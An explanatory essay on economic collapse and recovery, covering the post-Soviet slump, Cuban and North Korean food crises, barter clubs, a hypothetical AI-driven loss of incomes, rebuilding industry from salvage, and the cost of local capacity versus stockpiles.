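Shoppers in Qatar and Singapore always had money to spend. In an economic breakdown, many people don't, and firms may lose their suppliers too.

The largest recent case is the former Soviet Union. By 1996, official output in ten of its fifteen countries was less than half what it had been in 1989. Some of the missing work was still being done but not reported, though an estimate that includes unreported activity still puts the fall at 35% by 1994. A few regions had wars, but elsewhere the factories were undamaged.

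### How a chain of factories stopped

*Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) argues that much of the collapse happened because suppliers and customers could not agree on terms. Under central planning, a factory often had one supplier for each part and one buyer for its product, and officials could force both to cooperate. When planning ended, factories still depended on the same suppliers and buyers but had to bargain with them.

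Suppose a steel mill supplies a foundry, which supplies an engine plant, which supplies a tractor factory. A tractor sells for $8,000, nobody else wants the half-made parts, and steel is the only cost. The courts don't enforce contracts, so each firm makes its part first and negotiates the price afterwards. The engine plant and the tractor factory split the $8,000 equally. The foundry knows the engine plant will get $4,000, so it can expect half of that, $2,000, for its castings, and can't pay the mill more than $2,000 for steel. If an exporter offers $2,500, the mill accepts, and the country exports $2,500 worth of steel instead of making an $8,000 tractor.

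In general, the mill supplies the chain only if

other offer for the steel < price of the final good × (1/2)^n

where n is the number of bargains further along the chain. Here n is 2. If it were 5, an offer of just over $250 would be enough to stop production. With a binding contract signed in advance, the four firms would make tractors as long as the steel was worth less than $8,000 elsewhere.

Key workers can leave for similar reasons. In another of Blanchard and Kremer's examples, each worker produces and earns 1 unit if everyone stays and 0.2 if anyone leaves. Each also has an outside offer worth between 0 and 1.01, and must decide before knowing what the others will do. The offers average about half the current wage. Expected output is 92% of normal with two key workers but only 21% with three, because each of the three expects one of the others to leave.

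Self-sufficiency tends to cover goods that are easy to make, which are often not the goods that are missing. Soviet factories had long made some of their own supplies because deliveries were unreliable, and one industrial firm kept pigs to feed its staff. After the reforms, anyone could buy pork at a market, but a factory might still be waiting for an engine part that only one plant made.

### How much did complexity matter?

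If this account is right, output should have fallen further for goods with more complicated inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this with data on 159 goods in nine countries in the early 1990s. Their index of complexity is 0 for an industry that buys everything from one other industry and approaches 1 for one that buys evenly from many. Bread scores 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94.

Output of the average good fell by 46%. Output of goods as complex as medical equipment fell an estimated 13 to 34 percentage points further than output of goods as simple as bread, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. This fits the theory that complex production is fragile. But output of goods as simple as bread still fell by an estimated 25–38%, roughly, so complexity explains only part of the slump. The complexity index is also crude, and ranks logging as more complex than railway equipment.

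Buying from domestic suppliers did little to protect firms from shortages. In a 1993 survey in Kyrgyzstan, 57% of food-processing firms named material shortages as their main problem. Such shortages were about as common in industries where firms bought mostly domestically as in those where they relied on imports.

China's experience is more encouraging for decentralized production. Its output rose during its own market reforms, and Blanchard and Kremer suggest that one reason was Mao's earlier policy of spreading industry over many small factories, which left firms less dependent on a single partner. However, China also kept delivery quotas and a government strong enough to enforce them, so the small factories don't fully explain the rise in output.

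Economists have several other explanations for the post-Soviet slump. *Growth in Transition* (Campos and Coricelli, 2002) reviews theories that blame weak consumer demand or a lack of credit. Planned economies had no private lenders, and most firms had no savings, so a factory with willing suppliers could still lack the cash to pay them. Popov's *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* mostly blames sudden changes in relative prices and the collapse of state institutions. Part of the recorded fall in output also came from managers, who had exaggerated it to meet the plan and now hid it to avoid tax.

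Surveys of Russian industrial firms suggest that the main problem changed over time:

| Share of firms held back by | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortages of materials | 82% | 46% | 23% |
| Shortages of money | 18% | 45% | 62% |
| Too little demand | 4% | 51% | 41% |

The 1991 figure for materials is partly due to price controls, which mostly ended in January 1992. After they ended, missing suppliers were still a serious problem, but more firms lacked money. In an AI-driven slump, firms would probably start in the position Russian firms had reached by 1993.

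### What Russians grew on their plots

When Russia's economy broke down, many rural families could grow food on plots beside their houses, and millions of city families had gardens outside town. In 1990 these plots and gardens already produced two-thirds of the country's potatoes and between a quarter and a third of its vegetables, meat and milk, though almost no grain. According to official figures, their share of the value of all farm output rose from 26% in 1990 to 48% in 1995.

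Households' share of farm output rose mostly because other farms produced much less. Total output fell by about a third over those five years. If output in 1990 was 100, households went from 26 to 32 (67 × 0.48), while all other producers went from 74 to 35. The households' increase of about a quarter replaced only about 15% of the output lost elsewhere. The food was still very welcome in families whose employers had not paid wages for months, but the plots depended on the large farms for much of their animal feed.

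These figures are also uncertain because officials survey only some of the plots and scale up the results. Dairy News (2021) reports that more than 19 million households had plots and that the 2021 farm census covered only a sample of them. If the sampled families overstated their potato harvest by 20 kilograms each, the national total would be 380,000 tonnes too high. The full census of 2016 did not record output, so *Changes in Russia's agrarian structure* (Yanbykh, Saraikin and Lerman) estimates what each farm could have produced.

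The errors may be much larger than 20 kilograms a plot. The Moscow Times (2018) reports that researchers at RANEPA, a Russian state university, found that official figures overstated potato production by 36% and vegetable production by 17%. *The Role of Household Plots in Rural Areas*, which draws on 1995 surveys in three regions, concludes that the importance of the plots "can hardly be overestimated", but official figures seem to have overstated how much they produced.

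### Cuba and North Korea after Soviet support

When Soviet support ended around 1991, Cubans went hungry, but hundreds of thousands of North Koreans died. The table draws mainly on *Peak Oil Futures* (Friedrichs, 2012) and *Turning Back the Clock* (Noland, 2024).

| | Cuba | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Imports down 71%, 1989–93, by a CIA estimate | Oil from the Soviet Union down by over 75%, 1990–91 |
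| Government response | Garden plots, farmers' markets, tourism | Smaller rations, and no serious request for aid until 1995 |
| Food | Energy per person down 18–40% | Rice and maize harvests down by almost half, 1991–98 |
| Famine deaths | None on a comparable scale | Roughly 240,000 to 1 million |

North Korea had tried unusually hard to feed itself. Noland describes a policy of national self-sufficiency that the government extended to individual provinces in 1959. But only 17% of the land is suitable for crops, and winters are long. To make up for this, North Korean farms in the 1980s used more than three times as much fertilizer per hectare as American ones. Both the fertilizer and the irrigation relied on imported oil, so the country still depended on imports to grow its own food.

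Friedrichs traces the effects of the loss of fuel. Trucks could no longer take enough coal to power stations and fertilizer plants. The resulting power cuts stopped irrigation pumps and electric trains, which delayed the coal further. Farmers went back to using oxen, which also needed food.

North Korea's government then made the shortage much worse. In 1991, it launched a campaign urging people to eat only two meals a day instead of asking for help. Andrew Natsios, a former US aid official, said in a talk that the regime cut off food deliveries to the northeast to feed the capital (Wilson Center, *How Did the North Korean Famine Happen*). Noland and Haggard (2007) argue in *Famine in North Korea* that the government could have avoided the famine by continuing to import food commercially or by seeking aid aggressively.

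Nobody knows how many people died in the North Korean famine. Goodkind and West (2001) found earlier guesses ranging from 200,000 to more than 3 million. Noland puts the toll at 600,000 to 1 million. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, reconstructed the population from two censuses and reached a lower estimate of 240,000 to 420,000.

Local initiative saved some North Koreans, but much of it was trade. As rations failed, households, workplaces and even army units foraged, bartered and bought food from China, often illegally. These dealings grew into the markets that later fed most people outside the elite. A province that had strictly followed the official policy of growing its own food and trading with nobody would have done worse.

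### Did urban farming save Cuba?

*Beyond the "special period" (2019)*, a study of Cuban land reform, reports that 142,862 people received small plots in and around Cuba's cities between 1993 and 1998. Growing food there saved fuel because trucks had less far to go. In the popular account, city gardens rescued the country. Resilience's *Viva la Producción! Urban farming in Cuba* credits Cuba with "unprecedented levels of self-sufficiency" and attributes 90% of its fruit and vegetables to small local growers.

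But Cuba never stopped importing a large share of its food. Imports supplied about 50% of food energy in the 1980s, 44% in 1994, 39% in 2001 and 50% again in 2014. Even the fall to 44% is misleading, because people were eating so much less. *Beyond the "special period"* puts average intake at 3,100 kilocalories a day in 1989 and 1,863 in 1994. With those figures,

home-grown food before the crisis = 3,100 × 0.50 = 1,550 kilocalories

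home-grown food in 1994 = 1,863 × 0.56 ≈ 1,040 kilocalories

so Cuba was producing a third less food per person for its own use in the worst year. The true drop may be smaller. *Economic Sanctions Affecting Household Food and Nutrition Security*, a review, gives a fall in total food energy of only 18%, citing the same 1997 article as the land-reform study. In that case, home-grown food fell by about 8%. With either figure, the gardens had not replaced the lost imports by 1994, nor even made up for the decline of Cuba's own farms.

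The recovery is a fairer test of the gardens, because most of them were new in 1994. If Cubans were back to about 3,000 kilocalories a day by 2001, they were growing around 1,800 of them, more than before the crisis. That is an achievement, though rural farms contributed to it as well as the gardens. The other 1,200 came from abroad, and tourism and money from relatives overseas helped pay for them.

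City gardens were also a poor source of calories. Manitoba Co-operator, a Canadian farm newspaper, reports that they covered 35,000 hectares and grew half of Cuba's leaf vegetables, at a time when the country imported about 60% of its food. That area was around 1% of Cuba's cultivated land. Leaf vegetables would, however, have helped with the vitamin shortage. During the crisis, Cuba had an epidemic of optic neuropathy, a disease that damages eyesight. *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* links the epidemic to vitamin deficiencies.

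Friedrichs credits Cuba's survival partly to close-knit neighbourhoods and large families who shared what they had. Some farmers had also kept their own land under communism and still knew how to work it with little fuel. He warns against idealising any of this, since families lived together largely because the state had frozen the housing market.

Cuba later tried to expand small farming, with poor results. From 2008 the government leased out idle state land and doubled the area that independent farmers managed. Food production rose for two years, then fell back to its earlier level. Farmers had land but lacked tools, credit, secure leases and good markets, and thorny shrubs had overrun many of the fields. The reform suggests that a town that sets aside land for an emergency, but no tools or seed, may get little food from it.

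### Trading without money

When cash is scarce, people can still trade goods and work. Barter accounted for about half of Russian industrial sales by 1998. Marin and Schnitzer surveyed 165 barter deals in Ukraine and argue in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse* that barter helped firms reach agreements, because a supplier that could not trust a factory to pay later could take some of its goods as security. Campos and Coricelli, however, think widespread barter kept old firms trading with one another and made it harder for new ones to get started.

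Households have organised barter too. In the early 1930s, American farmers left crops to rot because prices would not cover the cost of picking them, while people in nearby cities went hungry. The Unemployed Citizens' League, founded in Seattle in 1931, sent its members to harvest unsold fruit and potatoes, catch fish and cut firewood. By the end of 1932, similar self-help cooperatives had spread to 37 states and had perhaps 300,000 members. One in Oakland, California, with about 1,500 members, ran a foundry, a sawmill and a soap factory. Members got 100 points for an hour of any kind of work and spent them on what other members produced.

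Most of these groups lasted only a few years. Farm surpluses shrank as prices recovered, and members still needed dollars for rent and petrol. Political quarrels weakened some groups, including Seattle's. From 1935, the federal Works Progress Administration offered public works jobs that paid cash wages, and many members left to take them.

Argentina's barter clubs grew much larger and collapsed faster. About twenty neighbours started the first one in 1995 in Bernal, near Buenos Aires. Members sold one another bread, clothes, preserves, haircuts and repairs, and paid with notes called créditos. In December 2001 the government restricted bank withdrawals, and unemployment soon passed 20%. By mid-2002, organisers estimated that 2.5 million people were taking part in several thousand clubs, though nobody kept a reliable count.

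Most of the clubs had closed within about a year. Organisers had issued too many notes, forgers had added more, and prices in créditos soared. A member could bake bread for créditos but usually had to buy the flour with pesos, so basic foods were the first to run out. Meanwhile, the government had begun paying 150 pesos a month to unemployed heads of households. The payments reached about two million homes, and the economy started to recover.

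In both countries, barter put idle people and goods to use within weeks, when neither employers nor the government was doing so. Many members left once they could get ordinary money. They seem to have regarded barter as a poor substitute for wages, which is a good reason to ask whether governments should provide the money sooner.

### If AI removed many incomes at once

If AI took over much of a town's paid work within a couple of years, robots might make bread and other goods more cheaply than ever, but residents would be short of money to spend.

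Growing and making things at home replaces little of a lost wage. Suppose a household used to earn $2,500 a month and spends $500 a month on food. If a garden and a barter club supply half of its food, it saves $250 a month, or 10% of the lost wage. If this takes 60 hours of work a month, the household earns the equivalent of about $4 an hour, and it can't use the food to pay rent. A cash transfer of $250 would be worth the same, take no work and cover any kind of bill.

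Home production can also hurt local businesses. The town's bakery has fixed costs of $600 a day and spends another $1 on each loaf, so each loaf costs it $1.20 when it sells 3,000 a day. If half its customers start baking for themselves, that cost rises to $1.40, and the bakery has to charge its remaining customers more or close. Cash transfers would bring customers back and lower the cost of each loaf.

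There is good evidence that cash can revive a local economy. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Dennis Egger and colleagues, 2022) found that every dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices hardly rose. Recipients spent much of the money nearby, and local firms had spare capacity to serve them.

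An American or European town might see a much smaller effect, because more of the money would leave. In the simplest model, if people spend a share s of each dollar they receive on things that other locals make, then

total local income per dollar = 1 / (1 − s)

A dollar generates $2.50 when s is 60%, but only $1.25 when s is 20% because most purchases come from distant automated factories. So local production could make cash transfers more useful to a town, and the transfers would give local producers the customers they lacked. But when one town buys less from the next, the next town loses customers. If every town did this, much of the gain would cancel out.

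Cash transfers have weaknesses that local production does not share. They need a working payment system and a government able to run it, and American states struggled to pay unemployment benefits in 2020 even though they had the money. A country with profitable AI companies could tax them to fund the transfers, but many countries have none, and the profits from automating their jobs would go abroad. A government can print its own currency to employ idle local workers, but not to buy foreign fuel or machines, which Cuba and North Korea ran short of. People in a country without AI companies to tax might depend on gardens, repairs and barter for much longer than Argentines did.

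No economy has yet lost a large share of its wages to AI, so nobody has compared these remedies in that situation. The biggest unknown is how long the loss would last. Americans in the 1930s and Argentines in 2002 were waiting for jobs that eventually came back. If AI kept doing the work, local exchange would have to go on for decades, and the cooperatives and barter clubs lasted too briefly to show much about whether it could. They suggest local exchange would need a more reliable currency than the crédito and a steady source of the things its members couldn't make.

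## How much industry could a region rebuild after a collapse?

Argentina's barter clubs ran short of flour even though mills were still selling it for pesos. If industry stopped across a continent for years, a region would have no working mills to buy from. It would have to make what it needed, salvage it from idle machines and buildings, or go without.

### A water pump, part by part

A town needs water pumps, and a pump looks like something a good mechanic could make. In a typical one, an electric motor turns a wheel, called an impeller, inside an iron casing.

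| Part | Salvage | Simple local version | Beyond a town's workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing and impeller | Old pumps | Scrap iron cast in a sand mould | Nothing essential |
| Shaft | Vehicle axles | A bar turned on a lathe | New alloy steel |
| Bearings | Idle motors | Plain bearings of soft metal | Ball bearings |
| Shaft seal | Spares, until the rubber ages | Greased rope packing, which drips | Ceramic and carbon seals |
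| Motor windings | Unused coils | Copper wire wrapped in varnished cotton | Enamelled wire |
| Motor core | The old core, which rarely wears out | None | Thin sheets of silicon steel |
| Speed control | Other pumps | A hand switch and one fixed speed | Chips |

A pump's bearings would probably fail first. They contain hard steel balls that a factory grinds to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, which no town workshop could match. But manufacturers all over the world use the same standard sizes, so a bearing from a factory fan may fit the pump. If a town runs ten pumps and each needs a new pair of bearings every three years, a matching pair from each of 100 idle motors would last the town 30 years. After that, a mechanic could melt a tin alloy over a fire and pour plain bearings, as many makers of pumps and car engines did well into the twentieth century. These would keep the pumps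 running, though they waste some power and need constant oiling.

A repairer can strip the coils out of a burnt-out motor and wind new ones by hand. Abandoned buildings contain plenty of copper, but insulating the wire is harder. Wire wrapped in cotton is thicker than enamelled wire, so less copper fits into the motor and it delivers less power.

These repairs need tools, which also wear out. A skilled machinist can make most of the parts for a lathe on another lathe, but the best cutting tips are tungsten carbide, and few regions mine tungsten. Hardened steel tips cut several times more slowly. Energy needs are modest as long as people remelt scrap. Melting 30 kilograms of iron for a casing takes about 18 kilowatt-hours in an electric furnace, roughly an hour's output from the old Ford that Williams and colleagues turned into a generator. Rich countries have about ten tonnes of steel per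 person in their buildings, vehicles and machines, so scrap would last a very long time.

A region with a good machine shop could therefore keep its pumps running for decades, mostly by using what the old economy left behind. Getting power to the pumps may be harder. Large power transformers are often custom-built and, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, take 12 to 24 months to produce, assuming the factories are working. A town that lost one might have to run its pumps from small generators nearby.

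The parts also have to arrive in the right order. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, by Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, presents a model that links the power grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and tests it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. A foundry depends on most of these too, and can't pour a casing if its moulder has to miss work to find food.

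### Why a chip is different

Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months, in a plant that costs about $20 billion. One of the machines required, ASML's most advanced machine for printing chip patterns, has over 100,000 parts.

In Kremer's model, the quality of each task is multiplied, so a region that did every task slightly worse would make a much worse product if the product took many tasks. If a pump takes 20 tasks and each preserves 99% of the product's value, the pump keeps 82% of its value. A product that takes 1,000 tasks keeps 0.004% at the same quality, and only 37% if each task preserves 99.9%. A foundry can also melt a bad casting and pour it again, but a chipmaker usually can't undo a bad layer.

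Simpler chips can be made on a small scale. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made one with 1,200 transistors in a garage, using second-hand laboratory equipment and silicon wafers from a supplier. Leading chips have tens of billions of transistors. A cut-off region would do better to salvage chips, which often outlast the machines they are in, and to find out early which machines can run without any.

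### Do instructions help?

Salvage and simple substitutes only work if somebody knows how to use them. *The Knowledge* (2014), by the British scientist Lewis Dartnell, is the best-known attempt to write the instructions down. It explains how survivors could farm, purify water, work metal and make basic chemicals such as lime, soda and acids. Its main advantage is that readers don't have to repeat the failed attempts of the people who first developed these methods. For example, people who already know that germs cause disease can boil water from the first day.

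But a single book can't include enough detail for every trade, and no group seems to have tried to rebuild even a village workshop from it. In 2009, the British designer Thomas Thwaites ran something like a small test by trying to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. It took nine months, cost more than £1,000 and lasted about five seconds when he plugged it into the mains, even though he had an internet connection and used a microwave oven to smelt the iron.

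A skilled person can do much better. In the 1980s the American machinist Dave Gingery published a series of booklets on building a metalworking shop, beginning with a charcoal furnace for melting scrap aluminium. He built the machines, and many hobbyists have followed his instructions successfully. They still bought the electric motors, bolts and steel bars, but those would be easy to salvage, so this is good evidence that the kind of recovery the pump would need is possible.

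Open Source Ecology, a project based in Missouri, is designing a set of 50 machines, including a tractor, a brick press and an induction furnace, that small groups can build from free plans. By 2014 it had built prototypes of about a dozen and fully documented only a few. People elsewhere have copied the brick press and the tractor, so the plans can work for people outside the project. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes the project as having blueprints for essential equipment "that can be made from scratch." That overstates what it has achieved, because the tractor uses a factory-made engine, hydraulic pumps and hoses. The project has not built the whole set or used it to support a community without outside supplies.

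Denkenberger and colleagues recommend testing emergency instructions on realistically untrained people and rewriting them based on the results. This seems more useful than adding more plans, since Thwaites had plenty of information but lacked practice. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that engineers have worked on storing data for centuries in quartz or DNA, but hardly anyone has studied how a low-tech society with a different language would read it. For a failure lasting years, paper instructions in the local language would be enough.

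### How a small loss of factories becomes a large loss of output

A region's workshops would also have to cope with missing suppliers. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, tried to estimate how much output disappears when part of an industrial system does. They first worked out how large an area a warhead of a given size would destroy, and laid those areas over a map of industrial sites. Then they took seven historical disruptions and fitted a power law, a curve of the form

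output lost = a × (capacity destroyed)^b

In the largest scenario, Russia hits the United States with 2,030 warheads and suffers proportionally similar damage. Industrial output falls by about 58% in both countries and by at least 20% worldwide. The two countries have a little under a fifth of the world's manufacturing, so their losses would account for only about half of the global fall, and the rest would occur in countries that no warhead had hit.

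Losing a small share of industrial infrastructure can cause a much larger loss of output. An earlier version of *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* reports that destroying 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure cuts output by 25%. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) puts the loss of output at 24%. Jehn and colleagues report that Japan lost about 30% of its industrial capacity and about 80% of its production in the Second World War.

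A curve that passes through 3%, 24% and Japan's figures has an a of about 1.5 and a b of about 0.52. It only roughly approximates the researchers' curve, but it shows the approximate shape.

| Capacity destroyed | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 3% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 80% |

If recovery followed the same curve backwards, early repairs would restore little output. Reducing the damage from 30% to 27% would restore about 4% of normal output, while repairing the last 3% would restore 24%. A region that could not repair all the damage would do better to concentrate on a few products with short supply chains, such as the pump, than to repair a little of everything.

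Seven cases are very few for a curve like this, and some of them probably exaggerate the effect of destruction. Japan's wartime factories were also short of oil, coal and ore because the Allied blockade had cut off most imports. The measured loss also depends on the period covered. After the 2011 earthquake, Japan's industrial production fell by about 15% in a single month, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced growth over the year by only 0.47 percentage points. Firms were able to find other suppliers and reopen plants because most of the country was still functioning.

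An AI-driven failure would probably disable factories without destroying them. If engineers could restore the software within weeks, the first month in Japan would be a better guide than the war. The model would become more relevant if the failure ruined machines or lasted long enough for equipment to rust and workers to leave.

Standard economic models don't offer a much better estimate. Jehn notes that they calculate new prices after a shock and usually treat the population as fixed. Jehn knows of only one study that models the world economy after a nuclear war, and it includes lower farm yields but leaves out everything the bombs destroy.

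### Features that help, and how they conflict

If outside supplies stopped, some regions would start in a much better position than others. The 2026 review of several kinds of global catastrophe by Jehn and colleagues is the broadest attempt to identify them. A database search produced 3,200 records. One reviewer screened the titles and abstracts, three reviewers skimmed the remaining 551, and 75 were kept after a full reading. Invited experts then added 77 documents from their own knowledge, without a shared search method, so just over half of the 152 documents reflect what a few specialists knew and considered important.

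The factors that came up for every kind of catastrophe include good government, democracy, low inequality, wealth, a large industrial base and decentralization. For a loss of infrastructure, the factors also include low reliance on digital technology, plenty of wood, stocks of industrial goods, low-input farming, and a power grid that can split into parts and restart.

These features often conflict. A large industrial base gives a region machine shops, spare parts and engineers, but it usually depends on digital controls and long supply chains. The failure would disrupt a region of small farms and simple tools less, but that region would have much less to rebuild with. The review describes this as a choice between having enough advanced technology to prevent a collapse and keeping technology simple enough to cope with one.

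Part of this conflict is avoidable. A waterworks can use modern controls every day and still keep hand valves and people who know how to operate them. A region will find it harder to be both industrial and independent of distant suppliers, because a bearing plant that would be useful to it stays in business by selling to many other regions.

Decentralization also conflicts with central coordination. Even a region with many producers needs someone to decide whether scarce copper goes to pumps or generators. American car plants switched to making aircraft in the Second World War because the government could place orders and direct materials to them. Jehn and colleagues suggest giving more power to lower levels of government. That would help most if it happened before a collapse, because local officials who need the capital's permission can't get it while communications are down.

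Much of the review's list rests on argument or modelling. The best evidence is on government and equality, which researchers were able to compare with results from the COVID-19 pandemic. That evidence does not show that a fair and well-run region can cast pump parts. This literature rarely covers large cyberattacks, the catastrophe closest to an AI-driven failure.

Jehn and colleagues' choice of countries needs similar caution. Australia comes out best, but this may partly reflect how closely a small group of researchers has studied Australia and New Zealand. Australia also relies on imported fuel and medicine. Jehn and colleagues inferred from their own list of factors that Switzerland and Uruguay would be resilient to infrastructure loss, but no source named either country as such.

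### Would industry ever come back?

Researchers disagree about whether people would regain modern industry at all after a catastrophe much worse than anything in the factory model. They have had little to draw on. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject.

Recovery first requires survivors. Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, considers disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and thinks extinction unlikely in all three. Leftover goods would support some survivors for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm or fish. Those survivors would also live in many separate groups. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all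 of them would is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,000

This calculation works like the ten-plant one for bread and has the same weakness, since one disease or a decade of freezing weather could kill every group. Rodriguez acknowledges that the groups' fates may be linked and calls the work a first step. The argument for survival is still fairly strong, because more than a billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves. But a village that can feed itself may still be unable to make machine parts such as bearings.

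The next premise is that survivors could use the tools and knowledge around them. The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video that summarises the argument, says that 80 million survivors could copy surviving machines, and that some of them would be engineers or chemists. This helps less with rare skills. If 1,000 people have a skill and each has a 1% chance of surviving, at least one almost certainly will. If only 100 have it, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none survive, and a lone survivor may be on a different continent from the people who need the skill. An AI-driven failure that stopped machines without killing many people would leave far more skilled people, but also far more people to feed.

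Critics doubt that the population would grow back. *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on research by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who argue that populations don't automatically rebound and that technical progress depends on having enough people. If they are right, a small society might keep its old pumps running for centuries but never grow large enough to support a motor factory.

Energy is another point of dispute, because miners have already taken much of the coal that was easiest to reach. MacAskill (2022) also worries about this, and notes Dartnell's conclusion that rebuilding industry without fossil fuels would be difficult. *Irrecoverable collapse* examines whether charcoal could replace coal. It could for iron. A tonne of iron takes roughly a tonne of charcoal, which takes about five tonnes of dry wood. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, so replacing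 all the coal would take around 9.5 billion tonnes of wood, several times what people now cut. But 80 million survivors who used steel at today's rate would need only 1% of that, and they would have the scrap left by 8 billion people. Brazil already makes millions of tonnes of iron a year with charcoal from tree plantations. Coal also supplied cheap heat for bricks, glass, cement and steam engines, so its absence would make recovery slower and more expensive, but probably not impossible.

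The historical evidence is mixed. A Happier World points out that Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, whereas Rome took 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and a region would have no such outside help in a global collapse. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp expects a collapse of today's global society to last longer and do more harm than earlier ones. When rulers fell in past societies, many people could go back to farming or foraging, and some ended up better off, but few city dwellers could do that now.

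Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers both extinction and permanent collapse unlikely but possible. In a comment on the video, he wrote that a more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. A region that rebuilt its foundries under a warlord would count as a success if judged only by its industry.

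The disagreement is mostly about the very long run. Even the optimistic A Happier World says that getting back to today's level could take centuries. Nobody in this debate gives good reason to expect that a cut-off region could make new ball bearings, let alone chips, within a decade.

### What preparation might be worth

Denkenberger and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the value of preparing for a loss of industry. Their plan consists of a backup radio network, tested instructions for producing food and tools without industry, and response plans for governments. The radio network would cost about $5 million and have ten large transmitters and 4,000 receivers that could print messages. A receiver would be within a day's walk or ride of 80% of the world's people.

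They measure the benefit as a share of humanity's "long-term potential", meaning the value of everything that people might achieve in the future. For a global loss of industry, the core of the calculation is

benefit = chance per year × years the preparation lasts × harm × share of harm prevented

The paper has two sets of inputs. Model 1 mostly uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll of an audience at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Model 2 uses the estimates of his co-author Anders Sandberg. The table shows the averages.

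| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global loss of industry, per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparation lasts | 25 | 20 |
| Long-term potential lost in such a disaster | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that harm prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Benefit | 0.48% | 0.0038% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

The preparation is about 200 times as valuable per dollar in Model 1 as in Model 2. The difference is about 300 times in the full models, which also include disasters that stop a tenth of industry. The biggest reason for the difference is the share of harm prevented. The 40% comes from comparing the audience's guesses, made just after a talk on the subject, about a disaster with and without $30 million of preparation. The 3% is Sandberg's guess, and neither figure comes from a trial.

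Denkenberger and colleagues then compare their plan with research on making advanced AI safe, assuming that $3 billion goes to such research anyway. Both models give at least 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparing for a loss of industry. For the last dollar of the plan, confidence falls to 88% in Model 1 and 50% in Model 2.

The value of the next dollar depends heavily on how much people have already spent. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that this value is inversely proportional to the total so far, which they put at under $100,000. In Model 2, this makes the next dollar worth about 70 times the plan's average dollar and 20 times a dollar of AI safety research. But they also note that earlier work on organic farming and Open Source Ecology may have been worth tens of millions of dollars to this cause. If $10 million of that counted, the next dollar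 would be worth only about three times the average, and AI safety research would be the better use of money in Model 2. They respond that some very cheap and valuable steps remain undone, such as collecting instructions for hand tools and giving them to governments.

They also tested the result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety research came out ahead on average only when they changed four inputs at once in Model 2, or seven in Model 1. They or their colleagues chose most of those ranges, which makes the test less reassuring. Denkenberger also belongs to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group that works on these preparations and would be a natural recipient of the money.

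A cheap experiment could reduce some of the guesswork. A few dozen people who had never farmed or worked metal could spend a season trying to follow printed instructions, with no phones and only salvaged materials. The results would show whether 3% or 40% is closer to what people can achieve with such instructions, though not how likely a collapse is.

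## Is local capacity worth its cost compared with stockpiles and spare suppliers?

A region can print instructions for rebuilding once and keep them for decades. Keeping a local plant that makes goods at a higher cost than a distant one is like buying insurance, because the extra cost recurs every year, and there are cheaper forms of insurance.

Suppose a region buys its water-treatment chemicals from a distant supplier. In 2% of years, something cuts off the supply for ten months and the region loses $100 million. A local plant could make 60% of what the region needs and so prevent 60% of the loss, but its chemicals cost $4 million a year more. On average it saves

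0.02 × 0.60 × $100 million = $1.2 million a year

The yearly risk at which it would break even is

$4 million / $60 million = 6.7%

or about one cut-off every 15 years. A stockpile that costs $1 million a year and prevents 40% of the loss saves $0.8 million a year on average. It breaks even at a risk of 2.5%, or one cut-off every 40 years.

At 2%, the stockpile and the plant both cost more than they save on average. The same is true of most insurance, which people buy because a dollar is worth more to them after a disaster. The stockpile is worth having if a dollar saved in the disaster is worth at least $1.25 in a normal year (1 / 0.8), and the plant is worth having if that dollar is worth at least $3.33 (4 / 1.2). Clean water could meet both thresholds, but furniture probably meets neither.

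The plant also has to keep running during the failure. If it uses the same control software as the distant supplier and has a 50% chance of stopping on the same day, its break-even risk doubles to 13%.

### When the stock runs out

In this example, the disruption causes a loss of $10 million a month. The stockpile runs out after four months, while the plant prevents $6 million of that loss each month for as long as the disruption lasts.

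| Length of disruption | Loss the stockpile prevents | Loss the plant prevents | Stockpile breaks even at | Plant breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $20 million | $12 million | 5% | 33% |
| 10 months | $40 million | $60 million | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 24 months | $40 million | $144 million | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 36 months | $40 million | $216 million | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The plant prevents more loss than a single stockpile in any disruption longer than about seven months. But the same $4 million a year would buy four stockpiles, which would last 16 months and prevent $160 million in losses. The plant would take about 27 months to prevent that much, so it is better value only in disruptions longer than that.

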